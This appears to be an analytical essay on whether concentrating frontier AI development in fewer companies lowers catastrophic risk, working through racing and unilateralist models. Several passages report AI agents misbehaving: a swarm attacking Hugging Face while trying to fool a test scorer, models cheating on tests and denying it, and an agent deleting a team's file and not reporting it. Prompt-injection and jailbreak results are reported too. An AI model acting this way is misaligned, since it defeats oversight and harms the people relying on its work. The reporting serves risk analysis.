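# Whether Having Fewer Frontier Developers Makes AI Safer

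## What it means to have fewer frontier developers

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. This takes so much computing power, money and specialist staff that only a handful of companies do it, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Moonshot and Alibaba in China. People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe (harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or an irreversible seizure of power) disagree about whether having so few developers makes one more or less likely. Their disagreement bears on mergers, licences, antitrust law and proposals for state-run AI projects, which could change how many organisations work at the frontier or how freely they may deal with one another.

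The case for having few developers starts from racing, which means developing faster, or with less safety work, than a developer would choose if it had no rivals. A cautious company with a clear lead can take its time over each new system. A regulator can watch four companies more closely than forty, and four can more easily agree to slow down. *Horizontal and Vertical Integration*, by the research group AI Impacts, makes the racing part of the argument and concludes that rival AI companies would do better to merge or cooperate. Most people on this side, though, ask for cooperation rather than fewer companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the existing companies to coordinate on how fast capabilities advance. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes a similar appeal to the labs. Such plans presumably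 work better with few parties, but they don't require the number to fall.

Opponents see the concentration of frontier capability, computing power and revenue in a few developers as a danger in itself. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that safety comes from error correction, which needs many researchers with access to the most capable systems, and that a few closed companies now decide who gets that access. The Civitas Institute, a think tank, adds that a smaller market is more prone to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public, and that competition pushes firms towards safer products. The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that an unregulated AI oligopoly harms national security, society,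 politics and the economy. Amodei, whose company gains from concentration, also said on a podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with it, as Fortune (2026) reported.

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) accept that competition can lead developers to skimp on safety research. They even say that a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition, because society would have time to understand and regulate the technology. But they also argue that concentration could make capabilities advance faster, because a few large firms earning rents (profits above the level that competition would leave) have more money for bigger models and more bargaining power over chip suppliers and scarce talent. They recommend keeping the market open to new entrants and regulating the leading firms somewhat like public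 utilities.

Vipra and Korinek don't estimate which mechanism is stronger, and the argument for monopoly depends heavily on the monopolist being "responsible". They point out that the profit motive works against the safety priorities that the leading companies profess. Their arguments also rest on different facts about the market. How easily a regulator can monitor developers depends on how many there are, the extra money depends on how big the biggest are, and the time for caution depends on how far ahead the leader is. These can change independently, so two people who disagree about "fewer developers" may be talking about different things.

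### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

Very few developers are at the frontier of measured capability. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. In mid-November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with 62 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was next with 60. Three weeks earlier, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index, Anthropic and OpenAI held all the top five places and Google's best model trailed the leader by eight points. A strict count could therefore have included two frontier developers in October and three in November.

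Users rank the developers differently. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, Google held the top three places in the week of 16–22 November, with Meta fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). A list based on computing power has five developers. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated how much computing power the leading American developers were using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The ranges are wide, with Google DeepMind's running from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

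In China, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the October index, when the leader had 58. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max followed in November with 43, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). The best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 32. How far the Chinese companies trail depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the old version of the index and 12 behind on the new one, and it had the highest score of any model on one of the nine tests, which has agents carry out tasks in a computer terminal. It was also the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters the developer publishes or plans to publish. The revenue gap is much larger. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

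Lawmakers tend to regulate models or developers above a certain amount of training compute, because they need a threshold that a company can check in advance. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and, according to the National Law Review, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 operations, to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI's search for models above 10^25 operations began with developers known to have enough hardware, including Microsoft, Nvidia and ByteDance. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more developers, while the frontier itself keeps moving up.

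A reasonable working list of frontier developers includes five American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI) and four Chinese ones (Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in front, so the count could be three or nine, depending on how close to the highest capability a developer must be to qualify.

### Four meanings of "fewer"

Having "fewer" frontier developers can mean a smaller number of developers, a larger share for the biggest, or a longer lead for the most advanced developer (the time a rival needs to match its current capability). It can also mean common control, where one owner or investor can direct several developers that still look separate.

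A standard measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each developer's share, $H = \sum_i s_i^2$. The inverse, $1/H$, is the number of equal-sized developers that would give the same concentration. For Epoch AI's five American developers, the compute shares are roughly 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 percent, so $H$ is about 0.22 and $1/H$ is about 4.5. By this measure, compute is spread quite evenly among the five.

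Suppose five developers, A to E, each have a fifth of the compute, and A is one month ahead of its nearest rival. The cases in the table change one thing at a time.

| Case | Developers | Largest developer's share | A's lead | Independent controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 20% | 1 month | 5 |
| A outgrows the rest | 5 | 60% | 1 month | 5 |
| A finds a better method and keeps it secret | 5 | 20% | 9 months | 5 |
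| One investor gains voting control of A, B and C | 5 | 20% | 1 month | 3 |

If A grows to 60% and the others keep 10% each, $1/H$ drops from 5 to 2.5. The secret method leaves $1/H$ at 5, although A now has nine months that it could use to be careful or to do something nobody else can match. In the investor case, $1/H$ is still 5 if shares are counted by company, but it falls to about 2.3 if they are counted by who makes the decisions, because the shares are then 60%, 20% and 20%.

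A developer can lead in capability without having the largest share of compute. Anthropic topped the capability index in November 2026, though it had used about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. A developer's share also depends on the total used to calculate it. OpenAI had 28% of the five American developers' compute but about 11% of the world's, based on Epoch AI's reference-case world total of roughly 16 million H100-equivalents.

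Common control is the hardest of the four to determine from public data, because partial ties between companies are common. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed Microsoft as an investor in both OpenAI and Inflection AI, and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind outright, as an investor in Anthropic. SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI arm. Five American cloud companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. An investor or compute provider doesn't decide how a developer trains its models, but either can put pressure on the developer, and a provider can withdraw computing capacity the developer needs.

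AI Impacts sees a possible safety benefit when a developer depends on a supplier, as long as the two are separate companies. If one company made all the chips, another collected all the data, and a third trained all the models, none would have a rival to race against, and each could slow the others down by refusing to deal with them. If one company owned the whole chain, safety would depend on that company's caution. But antitrust law usually restricts a firm less when it buys its supplier than when it buys its competitor.

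### How the number falls

The number of frontier developers can fall because some merge, fail or agree to stop, or because a government licenses only some of them or nationalises them. The five equal developers in the earlier example could become four in different ways. If two merge, the shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent and $1/H$ is about 3.6. If one fails and the others buy its chips in equal parts, $1/H$ is 4. If one stops under an agreement but keeps its chips and staff, four remain active and the fifth could resume within months.

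How the number of developers falls also affects which ones remain, and this may matter more than the share each one holds. Google chose who would lead its combined AI unit when it merged Google Brain and DeepMind in 2023, but nobody makes that choice when a company fails. If customers don't pay for safety work, the firms that spent the most on it could be the ones that fail. A voluntary agreement to stop has a similar weakness, because the developers most worried about catastrophe are the most likely to sign, leaving the less worried ones to continue.

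With licensing, the government chooses which developers can operate and can demand inspections in return. But established companies then have a reason to lobby for conditions that newcomers can't meet. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes this charge against Amodei's proposal to let the federal government block models that fail safety tests, and likens it to drug companies designing the approval process for generic drugs. Nationalisation would end the rivalry among a country's own developers and give the state control of their systems, so the worry becomes who could restrain the state.

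Amodei's proposed slowdown differs from all of these because every company would keep training models and the number of developers would stay the same. Critics expect it to increase concentration anyway. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports the objection that a slowdown among the largest companies could entrench them just as many others are trying to catch up. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

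Most of these routes also work only within one country. If the five American developers merged, the list of nine would shrink to five, with one American company and four Chinese ones. The domestic race would end, but the merged company would still have foreign rivals, which American regulators would still have no access to. So anyone arguing that fewer developers means less racing needs to specify which rivals a developer is racing against. Amodei treats coordination among companies in democracies as a separate step from coordination with authoritarian governments, where he considers compliance hard to verify.

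### Three kinds of catastrophe

The effect of having fewer developers probably also depends on which danger one is worried about. One danger is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. In 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. That case was much smaller and could be corrected, and nobody was hurt. Amodei fears that a more capable but no better aligned swarm could cause catastrophic damage. The likelihood of such a catastrophe depends mainly on how careful each developer is, how fast each one moves, and how many are taking the risk.

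In misuse, an AI system does what its user wants, but the user wants to cause harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. That user may be a customer or someone who has stolen the model. One developer's choices can undo another's precautions against misuse. Vipra and Korinek cite the case of Meta's Llama model, released in 2023, whose published parameters researchers used to devise attacks that also got around the safety restrictions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Having fewer developers would therefore do little to prevent misuse if a careful one left the market, though it might help a lot if the least careful one did.

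California's SB 53 defines catastrophic harm as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. That threshold is much lower than mass death, and a bad cyberattack could meet it. Evidence about accidents and crimes of that size is useful, but it is less informative about events a society can't recover from.

The remaining kind of risk is that those who control the systems, whether company executives or a government, use them to seize power. Having fewer developers affects this risk most directly, because other developers with comparable systems could resist such an attempt or refuse to help with it. A merger that ended the race between developers would also remove this check.

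## More developers, more chances of a catastrophe

In the simplest argument for having fewer frontier developers, each one is a separate chance of disaster. Suppose every developer has a chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe over some period, and one catastrophe is enough. Then the chance that all $N$ developers avoid it is $(1-p)^N$, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

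With $p = 2\%$, the total is about 4% for two developers, 10% for five and 18% for ten. Nobody knows the true value of $p$, and 2% is only an example. When $p$ is small, the total is close to $N$ times $p$, so halving the number of developers nearly halves the risk.

Total risk grows with the time developers spend building dangerous systems, just as it grows with the number of developers. Halving the number therefore doesn't reduce the risk if the remaining developers spend twice as long building such systems. If each developer has a yearly hazard of 2% (the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet), ten developers working for five years create a total risk of about 64%, and so do five developers working for ten years.

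Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a less mechanical version of the argument. Once some developers can build AI systems capable of seeking power over people, a growing number of others probably will too, and their beliefs, values and incentives will vary. Even if most are careful, some probably won't be. They may be overconfident about their systems, more tolerant of risk, or out of reach of the laws that restrain the others. But if building safe systems didn't take much caution, ten developers would be about as safe as two. Carlsmith also points out that drug companies compete hard without an obvious race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation and legal liability, and leaves open, as an empirical question, how much harm having more AI developers would do.

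If some developers are riskier than others, the effect of losing one depends heavily on which one leaves. Suppose four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 13.5%. Removing one of the four safer developers lowers it to 12.7%, while removing the riskiest lowers it to 3.9%.

### When the chances are not separate

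The formula holds only if the developers' chances are independent, and they probably aren't. As Carlsmith notes, the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated even if the developers never coordinate, for instance because safe systems are easy or hard for everyone to build. Suppose there is a 10% chance that standard training methods have a hidden flaw. If they do, every developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if they don't, there is no risk. Each developer's chance is still 2%, but the total chance of a catastrophe grows more slowly with the number of developers, because the cases in which different developers would cause one overlap more.

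The other problem is that $p$ may depend on $N$. If the amount of dangerous work is fixed, each developer does more of it when there are fewer developers. In the last column of the table, the individual chances always add up to 10 percentage points, however many developers there are.

| Developers | Independent, 2% each | Possible shared flaw, 2% each | Fixed amount of dangerous work |
|---|---|---|---|
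| 2 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 8.9% | 9.6% |

Going from ten developers to five lowers the chance of a catastrophe by almost 9 percentage points if the developers' chances are independent, by about 2 points with the shared flaw, and not at all if the work just moves to the remaining five.

There is some evidence that frontier models share faults. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked. This fault could have arisen separately at each developer, but developers train models in similar ways, with rewards for reaching a desired result, and a model can sometimes get the reward without doing the work. Having fewer developers wouldn't obviously reduce the danger of common-cause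 failure, where several systems fail together because of a shared fault.

The fixed-work case is an extreme version of what happens when a company closes and its competitors hire its staff and buy its chips. With five developers at 2% each, closing one lowers the total from 9.6% to 7.8% if the other four carry on as before. If each of them goes up to 2.5%, the whole gain disappears. Staff and chips could also end up with a more careful company, which would lower the risk. And a developer that stops under an agreement and leaves its chips idle passes nothing on. (Developers may also become more or less careful because they have fewer rivals, which is a separate reason for $p$ to change.)

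Removing a developer also does little if the remaining ones already account for most of the risk. Perhaps the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system determines the outcome, because a safe system could stop later ones from doing harm and an unsafe one would already have caused a catastrophe. Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of ever building such a system, and whoever is first has a 20% chance of losing control of it. The risk is then 10% with one developer, 17.5% with three and 19.4% with five, and it can never exceed 20%. Going from five developers to three lowers the risk by less than 2 percentage points, while halving the first developer's chance of losing control halves the risk however many developers there are.

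The number of developers also matters less when each one's chance of causing a catastrophe is very high. At $p = 60\%$, five developers give a total risk of 99%, four give 97%, and one gives 60%. So someone who expects almost any attempt to build such systems to end badly has little reason to care whether four or five companies are trying. The number matters most to people who think each developer's risk is modest and mostly independent of the others'.

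### The most optimistic judgement decides

A well-intentioned developer can also cause harm by misjudging a decision. Suppose five developers have similar models and all want what is best for the world. Each is deciding whether to publish its model's parameters. Publishing would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale, but nobody knows this, so each developer has to estimate the value. Their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.8, −0.6 and +0.3. The average is about −0.9, close to the true value, but the fifth developer publishes because its own estimate is positive. The harm then occurs even though the other four held back.

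Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Their model gives the same formula as before, except that $p$ is now the chance that one actor wrongly judges a harmful action to be good. If the actors' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the action's true value is −1, a single actor goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten.

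In the model, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of many estimates tends to be further above the truth than the highest of a few. This happens even though nobody is selfish and the estimates aren't biased towards optimism. One of the paper's real examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, expecting that they "could do little harm". Many others could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. Publishing an AI model's parameters is similar in that nobody can recall the copies.

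Actors who know about the curse can reduce the problem, even if there are just as many of them, by requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before they take it. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, an actor on its own should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should wait for an estimate of 0.54, and with four, an estimate of 1. But every actor has to know roughly how many others there are and trust them to follow the same rule, and a company that expects to profit from a release has an extra reason not to follow it. Sharing data and arguments can help too, although people often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

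The curse also applies in reverse when an action needs everyone's cooperation, because any one actor can block it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. An agreement to slow AI development could fail this way, and each additional developer is one more possible holdout.

This argument concerns actions that really are harmful. When an action is good but most actors wrongly think otherwise, having more actors makes it more likely that someone takes it. For example, a developer might publish a safety flaw that its competitors would rather keep quiet. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, stresses that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't support their case for conformity. So the curse is a fairly good argument against having many actors who can each release something dangerous and irreversible, and a weaker one against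 having many actors in general.

### Weakest link, best shot and sum

The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that people's separate efforts can combine into a shared result. The result can depend on the sum of the efforts, on the smallest one (the weakest link) or on the largest one (the best shot). Varian illustrates these with a city's defences in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. The strength of a single wall may depend on its builders' combined effort or on its lowest point. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

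Adding builders makes the city less safe if its safety depends on the least careful builder, and safer if it depends on the most careful builder or on the builders' total care. Suppose each builder's level of care is a random number between 0 and 1. With two builders, the lowest level averages 1/3 and the highest 2/3. With five, the averages are 1/6 and 5/6, and with ten, they are 1/11 and 10/11. The total also grows as builders are added.

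In Varian's model, adding builders makes a weakest-link system less reliable only if their costs and benefits differ. If the same were true of AI, bringing the least careful developer up to a common standard could do as much good as removing it. Under the independent-chances formula, however, ten equally careful developers are still more likely to cause a catastrophe than one, because each adds its own chance of causing one. Both problems probably apply to real developers, since some are less careful than others and even a careful one can be unlucky.

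How people's efforts combine also affects how much they contribute. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free ride least when the outcome depends on the smallest contribution (the weakest link) and most when it depends on the largest (the best shot), and their experiments strongly confirmed it. This is mildly encouraging, because developers who believed that any one of them could cause a catastrophe would each have a reason to do their part. But a developer that expects a large reward for being first has a competing motive that people maintaining a shared wall don't have.

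Misuse is probably the closest to a weakest-link problem, because an attacker can pick the model with the poorest safeguards among those capable enough for the attack. Loss of control also fits if a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible damage before anyone stopped it. But Carlsmith describes a slower route too, in which misbehaviour by many systems adds up to a catastrophe that none would have caused alone. The total amount of misbehaviour then matters more than the worst single system, so a few developers running a billion agents could be as dangerous as many developers running the same number.

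Defence is often closer to a "best shot" problem, where the outcome depends on the most successful effort. If one developer finds a reliable way to keep AI systems under control and shares it, the others can use it, so having more developers searching should help. More developers should also help with containing a rogue system, if the most capable defender can do it alone. For a seizure of power, the effect is mixed, because with fewer developers, fewer could attempt one, but the rest could offer less combined resistance.

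### How far apart the developers are

How much the least careful developer matters depends on how much less careful it is than the rest. Some evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests, which Gray Swan classes under loss of control, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, undermining the purpose of a task while technically completing it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting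 it.

Cheating rates for 20 models range from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. The estimates are imprecise (for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), so the order among the best few means little. But imprecision can't plausibly explain the gap between the lowest and highest rates, so on this measure the average model is a poor guide to the worst one.

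Cheating rates vary nearly as much among Google's models as they do between companies. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Counting developers treats all three models as one source of risk, although Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Neon. Removing Google from the market would remove all three, while a safety standard applied to each model could stop Flash and keep Neon without changing the number of developers.

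Which developer looks least careful also depends on the test. Google had the worst result on a test related to loss of control, but its newest models were among the hardest to fool with prompt injection, which is closer to misuse. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts the chance of a successful attack, across 15 different attacks, at 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

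None of these rates can be used as an estimate of $p$. Deleting a colleague's file is far less serious than permanently disempowering humanity, and a weak model that cheats constantly may be less dangerous than a very capable one that cheats once in a hundred runs. The danger also depends on how much people use the model. At a rate of 0.8%, a million runs would include 8,000 with cheating, though the rate in everyday use may well differ from that in Gray Swan's scenarios.

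A good score for a developer's latest model doesn't guarantee that its other systems are safe, either. OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in December, but its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test. A regulator choosing which developer to shut down might have picked OpenAI in July and SpaceXAI or Google in December.

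## How the number of rivals changes care and speed

In most of the calculations so far, each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe stayed the same as the number of developers changed. But a developer with more rivals may take less care or move faster, which would change that chance. Several researchers have modelled this as a game in which each developer does what is best for itself, given what the others do. In most of these models, adding rivals makes each developer more reckless, though the reasons differ, and in some versions it makes them less reckless.

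### Giving up safety to get there first

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ builds its AI first, the others stop, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and the smaller $\mu$ is, the more a team can gain by skipping them.

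A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the "enmity" between teams. If $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 1$ have both chosen a safety level of 0.5, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team lowered its level to 0.49, its chance of winning would rise by 1 percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.5 more to it than losing, so it would gain about 0.005. But it already wins half the time, and each of those wins would be 1 percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so it would also lose about 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

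With five teams, giving up the same amount of safety still raises a team's chance of winning by 1 percentage point. But a team pays for its own lost safety only when it wins, which now happens one time in five instead of one in two. So all the teams keep cutting until $s$ is 0.2, and the risk reaches 80%. With $n$ teams, the risk is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or zero if $\mu$ is at least $en$. Only the product of $e$ and $n$ matters here, so halving the enmity does as much good as halving the number of teams. At $e = 0.5$, two teams take full precautions and five have a 60% risk.

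In the earlier example, where the first developer to succeed determines the outcome, the number of developers hardly mattered because each developer's level of care was fixed. The number of developers can matter a lot if extra rivals make the eventual winner less careful.

Knowing more about rivals tends to increase the danger in this model. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its margin over the runner-up divided by $e$ (up to a maximum of 1). With $e = 1$ and a margin of 0.1, the leader gives up 90% of its safety to stay in front. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a hostile race in which precautions slow teams down a lot, and to a less hostile one in which capability matters much more.

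| What each team knows | $\mu = 1$, $e = 1$: two teams | Five teams | $\mu = 5$, $e = 0.5$: two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

When teams know only their own capability, adding teams lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Weak teams take the risks in this case, and the winner of five is less likely to be weak than the winner of two. In the bottom row, adding teams always raises the risk. Real frontier developers are probably closer to that row, because public tests rank their models every few weeks, though they know less about each other's unreleased systems.

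The race is also more dangerous when a small advantage is enough to win it. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that this is usually true in a related model of states competing for a dangerous military technology. In both models, everyone chooses a safety level once, but real developers can respond to their rivals, as in the two-firm game that Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse in *Racing to Ruin*.

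### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Developers also have limited staff and compute, and whatever they use for speed they can't use for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between the two as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

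The reason is probably similar to the one in the earlier model. Safety work benefits a firm most when its own system turns out to be the one that matters. More rivals make that less likely, but a firm still needs speed to win.

Because the total is fixed, this model fits a merger better than a bankruptcy or a new company. If two of five equal developers merge, the combined company has both sets of chips, both safety teams, and one fewer competitor. A new company usually brings in money and chips that weren't in the race before.

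Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, below which firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI. In larger markets, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them, because a firm that drops out doesn't escape a catastrophe that another firm causes, as UChicago Harris (2026) explains in an article about the research.

Suppose that a firm gains 100 if it wins the race to AGI without a catastrophe, that every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and that any AGI has a 30% chance of causing one. Even a firm certain to win then has an expected payoff of $0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 300 = -20$. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out still has a 30% chance of losing 300, so its expected payoff is −90. If it joins the race, doesn't change the risk and has an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is −55. So it joins,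 although both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region". In this region, even the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every firm doesn't deter them. This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology while building it, and why some ask for rules that would bind everybody. It doesn't show that they are sincere, since such rules could also keep newcomers out.

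The critical size also affects whether limiting developers' resources is a good idea. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the chance of catastrophe changes sign at the critical size. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of them on safety. Restricting compute could therefore work against a policy of reducing the number of developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting the ones that remain.

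Adding a developer can also help, since a government project that put safety first could lead private firms to behave more cautiously. In both this case and the merger case, whether the change helps or hurts safety depends on assumptions about the particular developers, and nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below the critical size.

### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast each lab will go when its safety effort is fixed. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to catch up, but it also prolongs exposure to each dangerous system. A catastrophe at any lab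 destroys the value of all of them.

Let $V$ be the amount by which one more month of takeoff, taken by every lab, lowers the hazard added up over the whole period. If the labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint value, they would accept another month whenever $V$ was larger than $r$, the monthly cost of waiting for their profits. A lab that decides for itself makes a different comparison:

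1. If it alone takes another month, the total hazard falls by only $V/N$, because it accounts for one $N$th of the danger.
2. Waiting costs it $r$, as before.
3. It also falls behind its rivals and becomes less likely to win a commercial prize. This costs it $\kappa(N-1)\pi/N$, where $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

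The lab stops slowing down when the benefit equals the cost, so $V/N = r + \kappa(N-1)\pi/N$. Multiplying by $N$ gives

$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

The right-hand side is the racing hurdle, which is how much safety another month has to bring before a racing lab will accept it. With three labs, Gan uses $r = 0.25\%$, $\kappa = 7.5\%$ and $\pi = 0.5$, which puts the hurdle at about 8.3%. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Adding labs raises it in two ways, because each lab counts a smaller part of the danger it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. (The prize's share $\pi$ falls as labs join, but not by enough to cancel this.)

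| | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption taken, like the 18-month takeoff, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that three racing labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research, and sets $\kappa$ to produce that result. So the model calculates what would happen with two or four labs if three had a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that they do.

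Gan also tries 25% as the input. The race is then less harmful relative to a common rule, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%. If the input is below about 11.8%, no value of $\kappa$ reproduces the assumed race. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates below that, at 5 to 10%, but those estimates aren't for a full-speed race, so the right input is presumably higher.

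Even on Gan's assumptions, cutting the number of labs is only one way to lower the risk. Going from three labs to two lowers it from 75% to 53%. Halving $\kappa$, so that a head start matters half as much, lowers it to 49% with all three labs still competing. If arriving early gave no advantage in winning the prize, the risk with three labs would be 12%, much lower than the 53% for two labs when speed matters.

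When labs are forced to do more safety work, they offset part of the benefit by speeding up capability research. If each lab has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%, but the labs also raise their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute.

Restraint by a single lab has a limited effect too. Suppose one of three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule. The others reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to everyone. In this model, holding back alone helps a fair amount, but it makes the lab much less likely to win the prize. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has argued that holding back alone wouldn't help anyone if rivals kept advancing.

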